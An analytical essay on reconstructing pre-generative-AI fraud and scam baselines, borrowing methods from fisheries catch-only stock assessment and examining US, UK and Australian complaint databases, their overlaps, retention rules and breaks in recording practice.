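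Martell and Froese compared their results with MSY estimates from full assessments of 146 stocks. For the 48 in the Northeast Atlantic, the Catch-MSY estimates accounted for 98.6% of the variation, which they call "excellent agreement", but even a crude rule such as "half the record catch" would probably have correlated well. The spawning fish in these stocks weighed anything from 1,000 tonnes to 12 million tonnes, and a huge stock has both huge catches and a huge MSY. The closeness of the individual estimates is more informative. The margins of error overlapped for 42 of the 48 stocks, and most estimates for the other 98 were between half and one and a half times the independent figure. This is a good result for a method that needs so little data, but the comparison covers only MSY and not depletion.

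*Estimating fisheries reference points from catch and resilience* (Froese, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to estimate biomass as well, and called the new version CMSY. CMSY looks for r among the higher surviving values, because r is by definition a maximum. It also assumes slower growth for badly depleted stocks, since the Schaefer equation tends to overstate their growth. A stock at 10% of k, for example, grows at only 40% of the rate the equation would give. For 76% of 128 real stocks, the CMSY estimates of r, k and MSY did not differ significantly from those of a model that also used biomass data.

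But Froese and colleagues had corrected some of the depletion ranges by hand where the default rules were obviously wrong. As they acknowledge, their results therefore apply to cases where managers have made no gross errors about the state of the stock. It is hard to know whether this is true for the stocks that most need such a method.

#### Counting collapsed stocks from catches

A cruder method skips the model and calls a stock collapsed when its catch drops below 10% of its highest recorded catch. Studies that did this classed 24–36% of the world's fisheries as collapsed, compared with 8–14% in studies that used biomass estimates from stock assessments. *Blood from a stone* (Free, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) cites this gap as a reason to distrust simple readings of catch trends. It lists causes of falling catches other than a shortage of fish, including new regulations, fuel prices,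 the expulsion of foreign fleets and civil war.

Some of the gap may be real. Free and colleagues also note that fisheries with full assessments are generally in better condition than the rest, so a collapse rate based only on them is likely too low for the world as a whole. The true rate could lie between the two ranges.

#### Eleven methods compared

Free and colleagues tested 11 methods that rely mainly on catches, including Catch-MSY and CMSY, on 135 real stocks with full assessments and 5,491 simulated stocks from an earlier study. The simulated stocks matter because their true size is known exactly, whereas the size of a real stock is always an estimate.

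The typical error in estimated biomass, measured against the biomass that produces MSY, ranged from 32% to 60% across the catch-only methods. In similar simulations, assessment models that also had excellent data on fish ages and lengths were off by 9–16%, and those with poorer data were off by 7–33%. The best catch-only method was therefore about as accurate as the least accurate full assessments. That method combined the results of four others, and its designers had trained it on the same simulated stocks.

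The methods did no better at the easier task of sorting stocks into underexploited, fully exploited and overexploited. Free and colleagues rated nearly all the methods "poor" after allowing for correct guesses made by chance. The two exceptions got their higher ratings in tests on the data used to build them.

#### Taking the catches out

Kell and colleagues (2022), in *Artefact and Artifice*, asked how much the catches contribute to the result. They took 85 stocks with full assessments and used a catch-only model to judge whether each was above or below the biomass that produces MSY. They set the final depletion with a more detailed version of the default rule, with six bands instead of two. They then judged the stocks by the rule alone, without the model.

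They scored the catch-only model and the rule by the area under a curve that plots correct identifications against false alarms. This score is the probability that a method correctly ranks a randomly chosen healthy stock and a randomly chosen depleted one. A coin toss scores 50% and a perfect method 100%. The model scored about 65%, as did the rule by itself, so running decades of catches through the model had added nothing to a rule that needs only the recent catch and the record catch. Kell and colleagues write that in these models "the data have no effect".

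With the default rule, the model also classified all 85 stocks as overfished. It could still score 65% because the score depends only on the ranking. The model could not be used to determine whether current fishing was too heavy, even when Kell and colleagues gave it the correct final depletion.

Adding an index of abundance raised the score to between 76% and 80%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the index, because the index came from the same assessments that were used to score the results. The test may also have understated how well the catch-only model works. Stocks with full assessments usually have quotas, so their catches reflect the regulations as much as the number of fish. In an unregulated fishery, a fall in catches may well be a better sign of a fall in fish, but those fisheries lack the data to check this.

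Researchers also can't check a catch-only model by the standard method of hiding some of the data and seeing whether the model predicts them, because the catches are its only data and it can't run without them.

Scientists still use these models because they have nothing better. *Assessing the sustainability of reef and demersal fish stocks in Northwest México* (2026) applies CMSY to stocks with little data and warns that the results are sensitive to the ranges chosen for r and for final depletion. It does not formally test that sensitivity.

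### Phantom recoveries

Free and Kell both treated full stock assessments as correct, at least for real stocks. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*. Full assessments combine catches with surveys, ages, growth rates and much else, and can have more than 40 parameters and settings, but they are still estimates, which scientists revise each time they reassess the stock.

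Edgar and colleagues used these revisions as a test. They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. An assessment made in 2010, for example, gives a biomass for that year, and a later assessment of the same stock gives a revised figure based on more data. They compared 756 of the original estimates with the latest figures for the same year. They measured depletion against the highest biomass in each stock's history, because most assessments do not give an unfished level.

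On average, the original estimates were 11.5% higher than the latest ones. The errors for single stocks were often much larger. 17% of the older assessments overstated the stock by more than half, and 8.5% put it at more than twice the latest estimate. Scientists had underestimated about a third of the stocks.

The overestimates for overfished stocks were concentrated in the final year of each assessment. Suppose a stock stays at 20% of its historical maximum for ten years. If the assessment gets the early years right but puts the last year at 28%, the graph shows a recovery. A few years later, a new assessment corrects that year to 20% but puts its own last year too high, so the recovery seems to start later. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. They give managers two wrong reasons to allow more fishing, because the stock looks larger than it is and seems to be growing.

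They then assumed that the latest assessments are as wrong as the earlier ones were, and corrected them accordingly. This raised the number of collapsed stocks, those below 10% of their maximum, from 13 to 24. The number below 20%, where too few young fish may survive to replace the old, rose from 41 to 53.

#### Is the latest assessment right?

Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, called the findings "invalid" in a press report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024). One of his reasons was that the latest assessment may be just as wrong as the earlier ones. Edgar and colleagues had argued that the latest assessment should be the most accurate on average, because it uses the longest data series and the most knowledge. Their argument is reasonable, but Cadrin's objection is stronger against some of the results than others.

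If two assessments of the same stocks both contain random errors, the stocks that look worst in the latest one will include some whose estimates are too low by chance. Their earlier estimates will tend to be higher, even if neither assessment is biased. Likewise, the stocks that look healthiest will tend to have had lower estimates before. Edgar and colleagues classified stocks by their latest assessments and found this pattern. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, and those for the healthiest stocks had risen by 23%. Sorting the stocks this way could therefore explain part of the contrast, and so part of the rise from 13 collapsed stocks to 24. Random errors alone would not produce the average overstatement of 11.5% across all 230 stocks, which is smaller but better supported.

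A later estimate can also differ because scientists have changed an assumption. FiskerForum (2026), a trade news site, reports that a 2025 review by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) raised the past estimates for Northeast Atlantic mackerel, going back more than a decade. ICES attributed the revision mostly to a new assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes. On the new figures, the stock had not been significantly overfished. One stock doesn't refute an average, and a third of Edgar's stocks had upward revisions too. But the review changed only the estimates of how many mackerel there had been, and a future review could change them again.

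Edgar's supporters include Rainer Froese, co-author of Catch-MSY, and Daniel Pauly. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, blame the bias mainly on complex models that overestimate how fast depleted stocks recover, and recommend returning to simpler ones. They have spent years developing and promoting simpler methods, so their preference is not surprising. They also write that 29% of the stocks that the FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are overfished. Edgar's paper also contains a 29% figure, but it is the increase from 41 stocks to 53, which is a different and smaller claim.

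Ray Hilborn, who has also criticized Pauly's catch reconstructions, said that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. American managers, for example, set the permitted catch below the estimated overfishing limit, by a margin that grows with the scientific uncertainty. But Bi and colleagues (2022) report in *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments* that managers have had little evidence on how large that margin should be. Edgar, quoted in Pew's *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025), also suggests having a "red team" of scientists look for the worst case.

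Even a correct biomass estimate can mislead if the level used to judge it is too low. *Sustainable on paper, but not in the sea* (2026), from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, reports on a study that found this problem in the Northeast Atlantic. Fishing pressure there has decreased and stocks are recovering, but the reference level in the official advice makes them look healthier than they are. Massimiliano Cardinale, a researcher at the university, said that "we are barely halfway there".

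### What carries over to fraud

Past catches constrain estimates of today's stock because a tonne of fish landed last year is missing from this year's stock, along with the young it would have produced. The Schaefer equation subtracts the catch with the term −C(t), which allows the computer to reject a history in which the stock would have run out.

Unlike past catches, past complaints do not rule out any present level of fraud, no matter how many people complained. If 3,000 people reported a fraud in 2019, that used up nothing criminals need in 2026. They can send the same message to millions of other people, or to the same people again.

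Past fraud could reduce present fraud, because victims who have lost their savings can't lose them again and people who have heard about a scam are harder to fool. It could also increase it, because criminals can pass on the names of people who have already paid and use money from one fraud to finance the next. The balance probably varies from one kind of scam to another. A population model of fraud would need measured equivalents of r and k. Catch-MSY requires these to stay constant, but every new payment app or means of contacting strangers would change them. So would generative AI, whose effect the baseline is supposed to help measure.

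The methods for filling gaps in catch records do transfer to fraud, because they don't depend on a theory of how one year's total leads to the next. They estimate how much people caught in a year, and a fraud baseline is likewise an amount per year. Multiplying the number of boats by the catch per boat follows the same logic as multiplying the adult population by the share who told a survey that they had been defrauded.

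Losing the population model matters less for fraud than it would for fish. Fisheries scientists need the model to infer the state of the stock from the catch, whereas fraud researchers usually want to know the yearly number of cases or the yearly loss itself. They still lose a check on their estimates. Fisheries scientists can reject a proposed history if it makes the stock collapse in the model, but fraud researchers have only looser limits. For example, the true number of frauds can't be lower than the recorded count after duplicates and mistaken complaints are removed. This limit is about as weak as the similar rule that k must be at least as large as the largest catch on record.

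Two of the tests are worth borrowing. Edgar's comparison needs only old editions of the same statistics. If a police force or a bank association has regularly revised its latest year upwards because some reports arrive late, the newest figure is probably too low, and comparing it with the pre-AI period will understate the rise. Regular downward revisions would have the opposite effect. A researcher who has the earlier editions can measure the usual revision and allow for it.

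The other is Kell's test of removing the data. Suppose an analyst assumes that fraud in 2015 was between 30% and 60% of its present level, fits various growth curves to the old complaints within those limits, and publishes a baseline of 45%, the midpoint of the assumed range. If the calculation gives roughly the same answer without the complaints, the baseline came from the analyst's assumption rather than the archive.

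## Which fraud and scam records survive from before generative AI

The table lists six sources from which a researcher could build a pre-AI baseline for the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia.

| Database | First year | Who reports | Unit counted | Finest public detail | Individual records or totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Sentinel (US) | 1997 | The public, other agencies, companies | Report, with any loss | State and metropolitan area | Totals; police can see recent records |
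| IC3 (US) | 2000 | Victims, or someone acting for them | Complaint, with any loss | State | Totals |
| CFPB complaint database (US) | 2011 | Customers of financial companies | Complaint about a company | Single complaint | Individual records, some with narratives |
| Police and Action Fraud (England and Wales) | 2013 as a single national system | Victims | Crime | Police force area | Totals |
| UK Finance | 2017 for bank-transfer scams | Banks | Case and loss | Type of scam | Totals |
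| Scamwatch (Australia) | 2009 (first annual report) | The public | Report, with any loss | State and type of scam | Totals |

Only the CFPB lets the public download individual cases.

### How a case enters each database

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, runs Consumer Sentinel, a shared complaint database for law enforcement. People report a problem online or by phone, in as much or as little detail as they like, and the FTC does not verify what they say. In the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), only 38% of the year's fraud reports mention a loss. Many of the others came from people who recognized the scam and wanted to warn someone, so a count of fraud reports is not a count of victims. The FTC also excludes anyone who reported losing $1 million or more from its loss figures.

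Some reports are themselves part of a fraud. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), a newsletter for the agencies that use the database, mentions two loan-fraud prosecutions in Texas that involved false reports of identity theft.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected complaints since May 2000, and police often send victims to its website. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign a crime type and sometimes adjust the loss. The FBI's *2020 IC3 Report* also describes sorting each complaint into a category, so IC3 was already doing this before ChatGPT. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says each complaint gets only one crime type. If a criminal courts someone online and then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment, the case must be recorded as either romance fraud or investment fraud. IC3 counts complaints rather than people,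 so someone who files twice may be counted twice.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about financial companies, so a scam victim usually appears in its database because of a dispute with a bank, such as a refused refund. Victims whose banks refunded them at once have little reason to complain. The CFPB sends each complaint to the company and publishes it once the company has responded and confirmed a commercial relationship with the consumer, or after 15 days, whichever comes first. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database* page, the agency leaves out complaints that it refers to other regulators, such as those about banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The CFPB has reworded the categories on its form, but each old complaint keeps the category that the consumer originally chose. This helps with reconstruction because researchers don't have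 to guess how an official later reclassified the case.

In England and Wales, local police forces recorded fraud until Action Fraud, a national reporting centre run by the City of London Police, took over between 2011 and 2013. Victims report online or by phone, and staff decide under Home Office rules whether the report counts as a crime. For earlier years, researchers have to use each force's own figures.

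UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, collects its figures from its members. The figures include people who told only their bank, and who are therefore missing from the police figures, but not people who never told their bank. Anyone can report a scam on Scamwatch, a website run by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, even if they lost no money.

### One victim, several databases

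Adding these databases together would count some victims more than once, because the databases share reports. In 2024 about 41% of the reports in Consumer Sentinel came through the FTC's own website and phone lines. The CFPB supplied 26%, the Better Business Bureau (a network of non-profit organisations that handle complaints about companies) 17%, IC3 3%, and the Australian commission that runs Scamwatch 2%.

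Suppose a man pays a deposit to a fake landlord and his bank refuses to refund it. He complains to the CFPB, IC3 and the FTC. If the first two forward his complaint to the FTC's Sentinel database, Sentinel could hold three reports about him, and an analyst who added up all three databases would count five cases instead of one.

The overlap between IC3 and Sentinel is hard to subtract. The FBI says IC3 receives a few thousand complaints a day, but Sentinel received only about 530 a day from it in 2024, so most IC3 complaints never reach Sentinel. The FTC publishes the number of reports from each contributor, but these counts combine all subjects, including disputes with credit bureaus and debt collectors, so an outsider can't tell how many of the forwarded reports were about fraud. Matching duplicates properly would require names and dates from the individual records, which only law enforcement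 can see.

The British sources also overlap, because the national police figures for fraud include cases that UK Finance and Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, refer to the police. In both countries, the sensible course is to use one database as the main series and the others as a separate check on its trend.

### Totals and narratives

IC3 files phone calls in which a scammer poses as a grandchild and begs for money under "Confidence/Romance", together with scams by fake lovers. Voice cloning makes the grandchild scam more convincing, but a researcher who has only IC3's "Confidence/Romance" total for 2018 cannot separate out these calls, and so has no baseline for them. The FTC's Sentinel database counts the same calls as imposter scams. The FTC publishes some finer subcategories, but these help only if one of them isolates the scam the researcher is studying.

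If the text of the complaints survives, researchers can reread them and apply a new definition. The only large collection of this kind among the six is the public CFPB narratives, in which consumers describe what happened in their own words. The CFPB published the first 7,700 or so in June 2015, as Price reported in *New Data & API* (2015), so the narratives cover more than seven years of the pre-AI period. It published them only with the consumer's consent and after removing identifying details.

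Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon (2024) used them in this way in *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning*. By December 2024, the public database held over 2.3 million narratives, and consumers had labelled almost 18,000 of them, less than 1%, as "fraud or scam". This is the database's most specific label for scams, but it also covers other kinds of fraud. Chadalavada and colleagues define a scam as a case in which someone tricks the victim into making the payment. In other kinds of fraud, a criminal takes the money without the victim's consent, for example with stolen card details. The distinction matters for a pre-AI baseline because software that writes persuasive messages or imitates voices is mainly useful for tricking people.

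The three researchers independently labelled the same 150 complaints and settled their disagreements, then each labelled 50 more. They believed the complainant unless the text gave them a reason not to. They classed 64% of the 300 complaints as scams.

They used these 300 to develop instructions for two language models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini received a definition of a scam and two worked examples. GPT-4 answered two narrower questions: whether someone had stolen the complainant's money or tricked them into handing it over, and whether the recipient was an impostor or unknown company rather than a reputable one. The combined system, or ensemble, classed a complaint as a scam only if all three answers indicated one.

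In the test on the 300 complaints, 95% of those the ensemble flagged were scams (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the scams (its recall). These scores are probably too high, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same complaints. But they then ran the ensemble on 2,569 other complaints with the "fraud or scam" label, all from 2024. It flagged 1,333, and the researchers read 133 of these and agreed that 97% were scams.

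An analyst can use precision and recall to correct the count. If 97% of the 1,333 flagged complaints were scams, the ensemble found about 1,293. If those were 84% of all the scams in the batch, there were about 1,540, or 60% of the complaints, compared with the 52% that the ensemble flagged. The analyst could do the same for complaints from 2019 and compare the two years. Errors that stay constant would largely cancel out, much as constant under-reporting does, but the analyst would have to hand-label a sample from each year to check that the error rates were constant.

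#### Complaints without the label

The ensemble did far worse on a random sample of complaints without the "fraud or scam" label. Only 25% of the complaints it flagged were scams (precision), and it found only 33% of the scams in the sample (recall).

The low precision is unsurprising when scams are rare, because even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 unlabelled complaints describe scams, and the ensemble finds 33 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, that adds 99 false alarms, three for every scam it finds.

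This is a serious limitation because more than 99% of the narratives lack the label. If 1% of those described a scam, that would be about 23,000 cases, more than the whole labelled set. A baseline that relied on the label could miss most of the scams in the archive, while most of the complaints in a baseline that relied on this ensemble would not be about scams. Chadalavada and colleagues say they did not design the ensemble as a general scam detector. The models they used are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. Anyone who has the narratives can rerun the test with a newer model, which is another reason to prefer narratives to totals.

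Some of the errors came from details that had little to do with the crime. One complainant reported that somebody had taken money from a company's Citibank account, but wrote mostly about the trouble of dealing with the bank. In one answer, GPT-4 treated the poor customer service as a sign of a scam. Performance also dropped when a complaint ran beyond about 3,000 characters or named a company. If people now draft their complaints with chatbots and the complaints get longer, a model may make more mistakes on recent complaints than on those from 2019, and an analyst could mistake the difference for a change in fraud.

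### How long the records will last

The FTC deletes Sentinel reports that are more than five years old. It says it does this twice a year and keeps only the reports that a member agency has asked it to preserve for a lawsuit. By December 2026, this rule should have removed almost everything from before the autumn of 2021, leaving little more than a year of pre-AI reports. If the schedule holds, those will be gone by the spring of 2028, and even investigators with full access will be able to read only the pre-ChatGPT reports kept for lawsuits.

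The published totals go back to 2001 and will survive, but the total for a past year can change from one edition to the next. Some contributors send in their complaints after the year has ended, and new contributors often bring reports from previous years. A researcher should note which edition a figure came from.

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, calling them unverified, one-sided and "a less-than-representative sample". It said it was placing the already published narratives in its online reading room for Freedom of Information Act releases. *CFPB Pulls 3M Complaint Narratives*, a newsletter from the business-data vendor Cobalt Intelligence, reports that this archive had not appeared by 22 August, although the public database was still supplying 3.84 million narratives. Anyone who needs them would be wise to keep a copy.

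The announcement affects the later side of the comparison more than the baseline. The narratives from 2015 to 2022 should remain available, but without new ones, researchers can follow scams in consumers' own words only up to the summer of 2026. After that, the public records contain only coded fields such as the date, the company and the issue.

Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, rejects the agency's reasons. Pluta writes that no narrative became public until the company had confirmed that the complainant was a real customer, which makes the narratives better verified than online reviews. This check is good evidence that the complainants are real, but it doesn't establish that events happened as they described. The CFPB is right that the sample is unrepresentative, which makes it unsuitable for estimating how many Americans fell for scams in 2019.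 It can still show changes in the mix of scams, provided that the kinds of people who complain and consent to publication have stayed roughly the same.

### Traces outside the complaint files

Fraud leaves indirect evidence, much as fishing does in the fuel that boats burn. Some of this evidence exists even when the victim never complained to an authority.

Bank refunds are one example. A bank that reimburses a customer has to record the date and amount of the payment in its accounts. But whether it pays depends on the rules. Chadalavada and colleagues note that American financial institutions generally have to protect customers against fraud but are less bound to compensate people who were tricked into paying. American refunds will therefore be a better guide to stolen card details than to scams. In Britain, refunds for most bank-transfer scams became compulsory in October 2024, so a rise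 in refunds after that date could come entirely from the new rule.

Phone companies' counts of blocked calls have a similar weakness, since they go up when the filters improve. The FTC separately counts complaints about unwanted calls, which were about 48% lower in the 2025 financial year than in 2021. This drop doesn't establish that phone fraud halved, because many unwanted calls are ordinary sales calls, people have no reason to complain about calls that were blocked, and criminals can switch to texts and emails.

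Cryptocurrency payments are more promising. Bitcoin and many similar currencies keep a permanent public ledger, the blockchain, which shows the date and amount of each payment and the addresses it moved between. If a victim identifies a criminal's address in 2026, an investigator can look up everything that address received in 2019, including payments from people who never reported them, which no complaint database can show. Someone still has to identify the address and then separate victims' payments from the criminal's own transfers. Investigators have had longer to find old addresses than new ones, so totals for the most recent years will tend to be too low. The ledger also omits victims who paid in other ways, as nearly all did in 2015.

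Court files contain far more detail about how a fraud worked. An indictment may set out the script, the false names and the path of the money, some of which the victim never knew. These files can help establish whether criminals were already using a particular method in, say, 2018, but they are a poor guide to how common it was, because a case gets to court only if the police catch someone, often years later. Court clerks may also still have older scam reports in their files. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) describes a new project to collect such reports from federal, state and county courts, mostly about callers who pose as officials or claim that the victim has missed jury duty.

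*The Trajectory of Romance Scams in the U.S.* (Herrera and Hastings, 2024) found that indirect traces can contradict complaint figures. IC3's count of romance-scam victims fell by 22%, from 24,299 in 2021 to 19,021 in 2022. But Google searches for "romance scam" had been climbing steadily since about 2010. Herrera and Hastings also collected 12,006 news articles on the subject and found that the number of articles had grown by an average of 66% a year since 2008. They concluded that romance scams were increasing and that low reporting rates had probably hidden the rise.

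The claim about reporting rates may be right, but the evidence for an increase in romance scams is weak. Searches and articles measure attention, which can grow because of a popular documentary as easily as because of more crime. Refunds and blockchain payments are more closely tied to the money victims lost, much as fuel is a good guide to fishing because a motorboat can't go out without it. The search data also show "romance scam" replacing older terms such as "sweetheart scam", so some of its growth is a change of vocabulary. The fall in romance scam complaints to IC3 may have another explanation too. IC3 assigns each complaint only one crime type, so analysts may have counted more of the romance scams that involved fake investments as investment fraud.

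## Finding and correcting changes in recording practice

A series break is a jump or bend in a series of figures caused by a change in how cases are collected, defined or counted. Any fraud series that spans November 2022 is likely to contain several. It is best to look for them both in the agency's descriptions of its methods, such as the notes to its annual reports, and in the figures themselves, where a break often appears as a jump on one date in one channel or category. Agencies don't announce every change, and a jump with no documented change in method could be a real rise in fraud.

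### Where the breaks come from

New contributors are a common cause of changes in recording practice. The FTC added 70 data sources to Consumer Sentinel in 2025. The database had nearly 180 by March 2026, according to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) to a congressional committee. Fraud reports rose from 2.6 million in 2024 to 3 million in 2025, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new sources, because some of them send no data. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports directly in 2025. Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle only link to the FTC's reporting website, so reports from victims who follow those links probably can't be distinguished from reports by other members of the public.

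A new collection channel can have a larger effect. Fraud recording in England and Wales moved from local police forces to Action Fraud, and then, on 4 December 2025, to Report Fraud (Action Fraud, *Report Fraud service goes live*, 2025). Victims using Action Fraud's online tool had to pick their offence from a list, but the new system's designers planned for it to work out the offence from victims' answers to questions.

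The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* describes the first annual figures after the switch. Reported losses from hacked email and social media accounts rose 417%, from £1.2 million to £6.3 million, and the number of victims reporting a loss rose from 226 to 2,325. The police attributed much of this to better identification and recording, noting that 92% of the reports with a loss arrived in the second half of the financial year, when the switch took place. The average loss also fell, from about £5,300 to £2,700, which is consistent with the new system picking up smaller cases. But about 190 reports arrived in the first half of the year, compared with an average of 113 per half-year the year before, so some of the growth may have started before the new system, though these numbers are small.

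Sometimes the agency changes what it counts. In October 2015 the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people about their experience of crime, added questions on fraud and computer misuse. *UK crime rate inflated by addition of cybercrime statistics* (2015), a news story from that month, reports that the survey's existing measure had fallen 8% in a year, to about 6.5 million crimes. A trial of the new questions found another 5.1 million frauds and 2.5 million other digital offences, enough to more than double the total in a year when crime fell on the old definition. The trial is also an unsafe starting point for a fraud series. The first full year of the main survey gave about 3.6 million frauds, 30% fewer than the trial, and much of that drop is probably due to the change from a small trial to the full survey.

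Stricter compliance with recording rules can change crime figures even when the rules stay the same. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces had failed to record about 19% of all crimes reported to them, and 33% of violent offences. If a force that recorded 67% of reported violence improved to 95%, its count would rise by 42% even if violence and reporting stayed the same. Recorded violence rose steeply in the following years, while the crime survey showed no comparable rise.

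For fraud, nobody can make even this rough calculation. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found that the inspectorate had never examined how accurately the City of London Police records fraud. Police-recorded fraud also depends on how many cases other organisations pass on. It rose 11% in the year to June 2024, partly because UK Finance had worked with its members to refer more cases, according to the trade news site Finextra. UK Finance's referrals rose 22%, while reports to Action Fraud rose 7% and those from Cifas fell 1%.

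### The jump from 27% to 38%

Some breaks come without an explanation. The FTC (2025) announced in March 2025 that Americans had reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The number of fraud reports had stayed about the same, but the share that mentioned a loss had risen from 27% to 38%. An official quoted in the announcement said the data showed that scammers' tactics were constantly evolving. A reader could easily conclude that scams had become much better at taking people's money and, since this was 2024, that AI was the reason.

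Researchers can check this against different types of fraud using the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2023* (2024) and the edition for 2024.

| Share of reports that mention a loss | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams | 21% | 22% |
| Business and job opportunities | 32% | 36% |
| Investments | 75% | 79% |
| Online shopping and negative reviews | 53% | 76% |
| Travel, vacations and timeshares | 22% | 67% |
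| Health care | 7% | 51% |
| Telephone and mobile services | 11% | 39% |
| Internet services | 7% | 28% |
| All fraud | 27% | 38% |

The share hardly moved for imposter scams, in which criminals pose as officials, lovers or relatives in trouble, although the increase should have been largest there if cloned voices and fluent messages were behind it. The big jumps were in categories that include many disputes over purchases, such as goods that never arrived and subscriptions that customers couldn't cancel. Multiplying each category's share by its number of reports suggests that the last five categories in the table accounted for about 210,000 of the 297,000 additional loss reports.

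The victims' ages are a better clue. Slightly under half of each year's fraud reports include a usable age, and the share of these with a loss barely changed. It was 44% in both years for people in their twenties, and it fell from 25% to 24% for people in their seventies. Across all age groups, weighted by size, it was about 35% in both years. The whole increase must therefore come from the reports without an age, where the share with a loss doubled from about 20% to about 41%. It is hard to think of a change in criminals' methods that would affect only people whose age is missing from the database.

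Another possible explanation is that people became less interested in reporting scams they had spotted in time. Reports about prizes and lotteries, which seldom involve a loss, did fall by 60,000, but removing that many reports from the 2023 figures would raise the overall share with a loss by less than half a percentage point. The FTC also updated its report categories in October 2024. If the update moved complaints about purchases into the fraud total and others out, the share with a loss would rise, but the two groups would have had to be nearly equal in size to leave the total so stable.

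The best explanation is that a large contributor began to pass on the amounts its complainants had lost, or that the FTC began to read them from a field it had previously ignored. Either change would explain why the extra reports lack ages and cluster in a few categories. The Better Business Bureau, which sends in about a million reports a year, is an obvious candidate, but this is a guess because the data books don't break losses down by contributor. The FTC could settle this by publishing, for both years, the share of each contributor's reports that included a loss.

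The increase in dollars lost seems to have a separate cause, although the FTC's announcement attributes it to the higher share. Two thirds of the additional loss reports were for $1,000 or less. The five categories with the big jumps supplied about 70% of the additional loss reports but only $420 million, or 17%, of the additional money. Most of the rest of the money came from investment and imposter scams, and the number of reported losses above $10,000 rose by 27%, much like the dollar total. An FTC (2025) report on older consumers also shows large reported losses becoming more common over a longer period. The number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing more than $100,000 rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 5,125 in 2024. The count of loss reports therefore can't be used across 2023 and 2024 without a correction, but this break probably affects the dollar total much less.

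### Keeping the contributors fixed

The simplest way to correct for new contributors is to leave them out and calculate the trend only from organisations that sent reports throughout the period. Suppose two agencies together sent 6,000 reports in 2019 and 6,600 in 2025, and a bank that joined in 2023 sent another 3,000 in 2025. The raw total rises 60%, from 6,000 to 9,600, but the two agencies' total rises only 10%.

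Similarly, when the FTC ranks the states by complaints per head, it leaves out contributors that cover only one state, so that a state doesn't rank higher just because its attorney general shares complaints.

Even in a fixed panel, the contributors can change. Consumer Sentinel took in about 923,000 more reports of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023. According to the FTC's table of contributors, 726,000 of these, or nearly four fifths, came from the CFPB, which was already a contributor. Most of the growth was in complaints about credit bureaus, which the FTC doesn't count as fraud, so it didn't inflate the fraud series. If the CFPB's growth had been in scam complaints, using a fixed panel would not have removed any of it.

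A panel also shrinks when a contributor leaves. In spring 2026 the FTC reported that the National Center for Disaster Fraud, a long-standing contributor, had closed, so an analyst who wants the same members in every year must now remove its reports from the earlier years too. A new contributor may also attract victims who would otherwise have gone to an old one. If 500 of the bank's 3,000 customers would have complained to one of the two agencies, the panel would have counted 7,100 complaints, a rise of 18% instead of 10%.

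The worst problem is that agencies look for new sources of reports where they see fraud growing. In spring 2025 the FTC noted a rise in text messages that demand payment for invented road tolls. By the autumn, it had 44 sources of toll-scam reports, covering 34 states. In the 2024 reports, text messages were the third most common way for scammers to reach people, and in the 2025 reports they were the most common. Presumably some of that change reflects a real wave of toll scams and some reflects the new sources. A panel without the toll agencies would remove the effect of the new sources but would also lose any part of the wave that only those agencies could see.

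### Double coding and link factors

When counting rules change, the standard remedy is double coding, in which staff classify the same cases under both the old and new rules. Dividing the new count by the old one gives a link factor, which converts old figures to the new rules.

Suppose that in the overlap year an agency counts 8,000 frauds by the old rule and 10,000 by the new one. The link factor is 10,000 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25. If an earlier year had 6,000 frauds by the old rule, the adjusted count is 6,000 × 1.25, or 7,500. If a later year has 12,000 by the new rule, the rise between those two years is 60%. Without the adjustment, it would appear to be 100%.

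Health statisticians have done this for decades because they code causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which is revised periodically. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. To prepare, the National Center for Health Statistics took death certificates from 1996 that it had already coded under ICD-9 and coded them again under ICD-10. Health statisticians call the resulting link factor a comparability ratio, which is the number of deaths under the new code divided by the number under the old one.

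For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, mainly because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of some other disease. Recorded deaths from the two fell from about 92,000 in 1998 to 64,000 in 1999, but the rule change accounts for almost all of that fall, since multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.70 gives about 64,000. For Alzheimer's disease the ratio was about 1.55. Recorded deaths nearly doubled, from 22,700 to 44,500, but the adjusted figure for 1998 is about 35,200, which leaves a rise of 26% that the rule change doesn't explain. More people may have died of the disease, or doctors may have become more willing to write it on the certificate, and we can't tell which by recoding the certificates.

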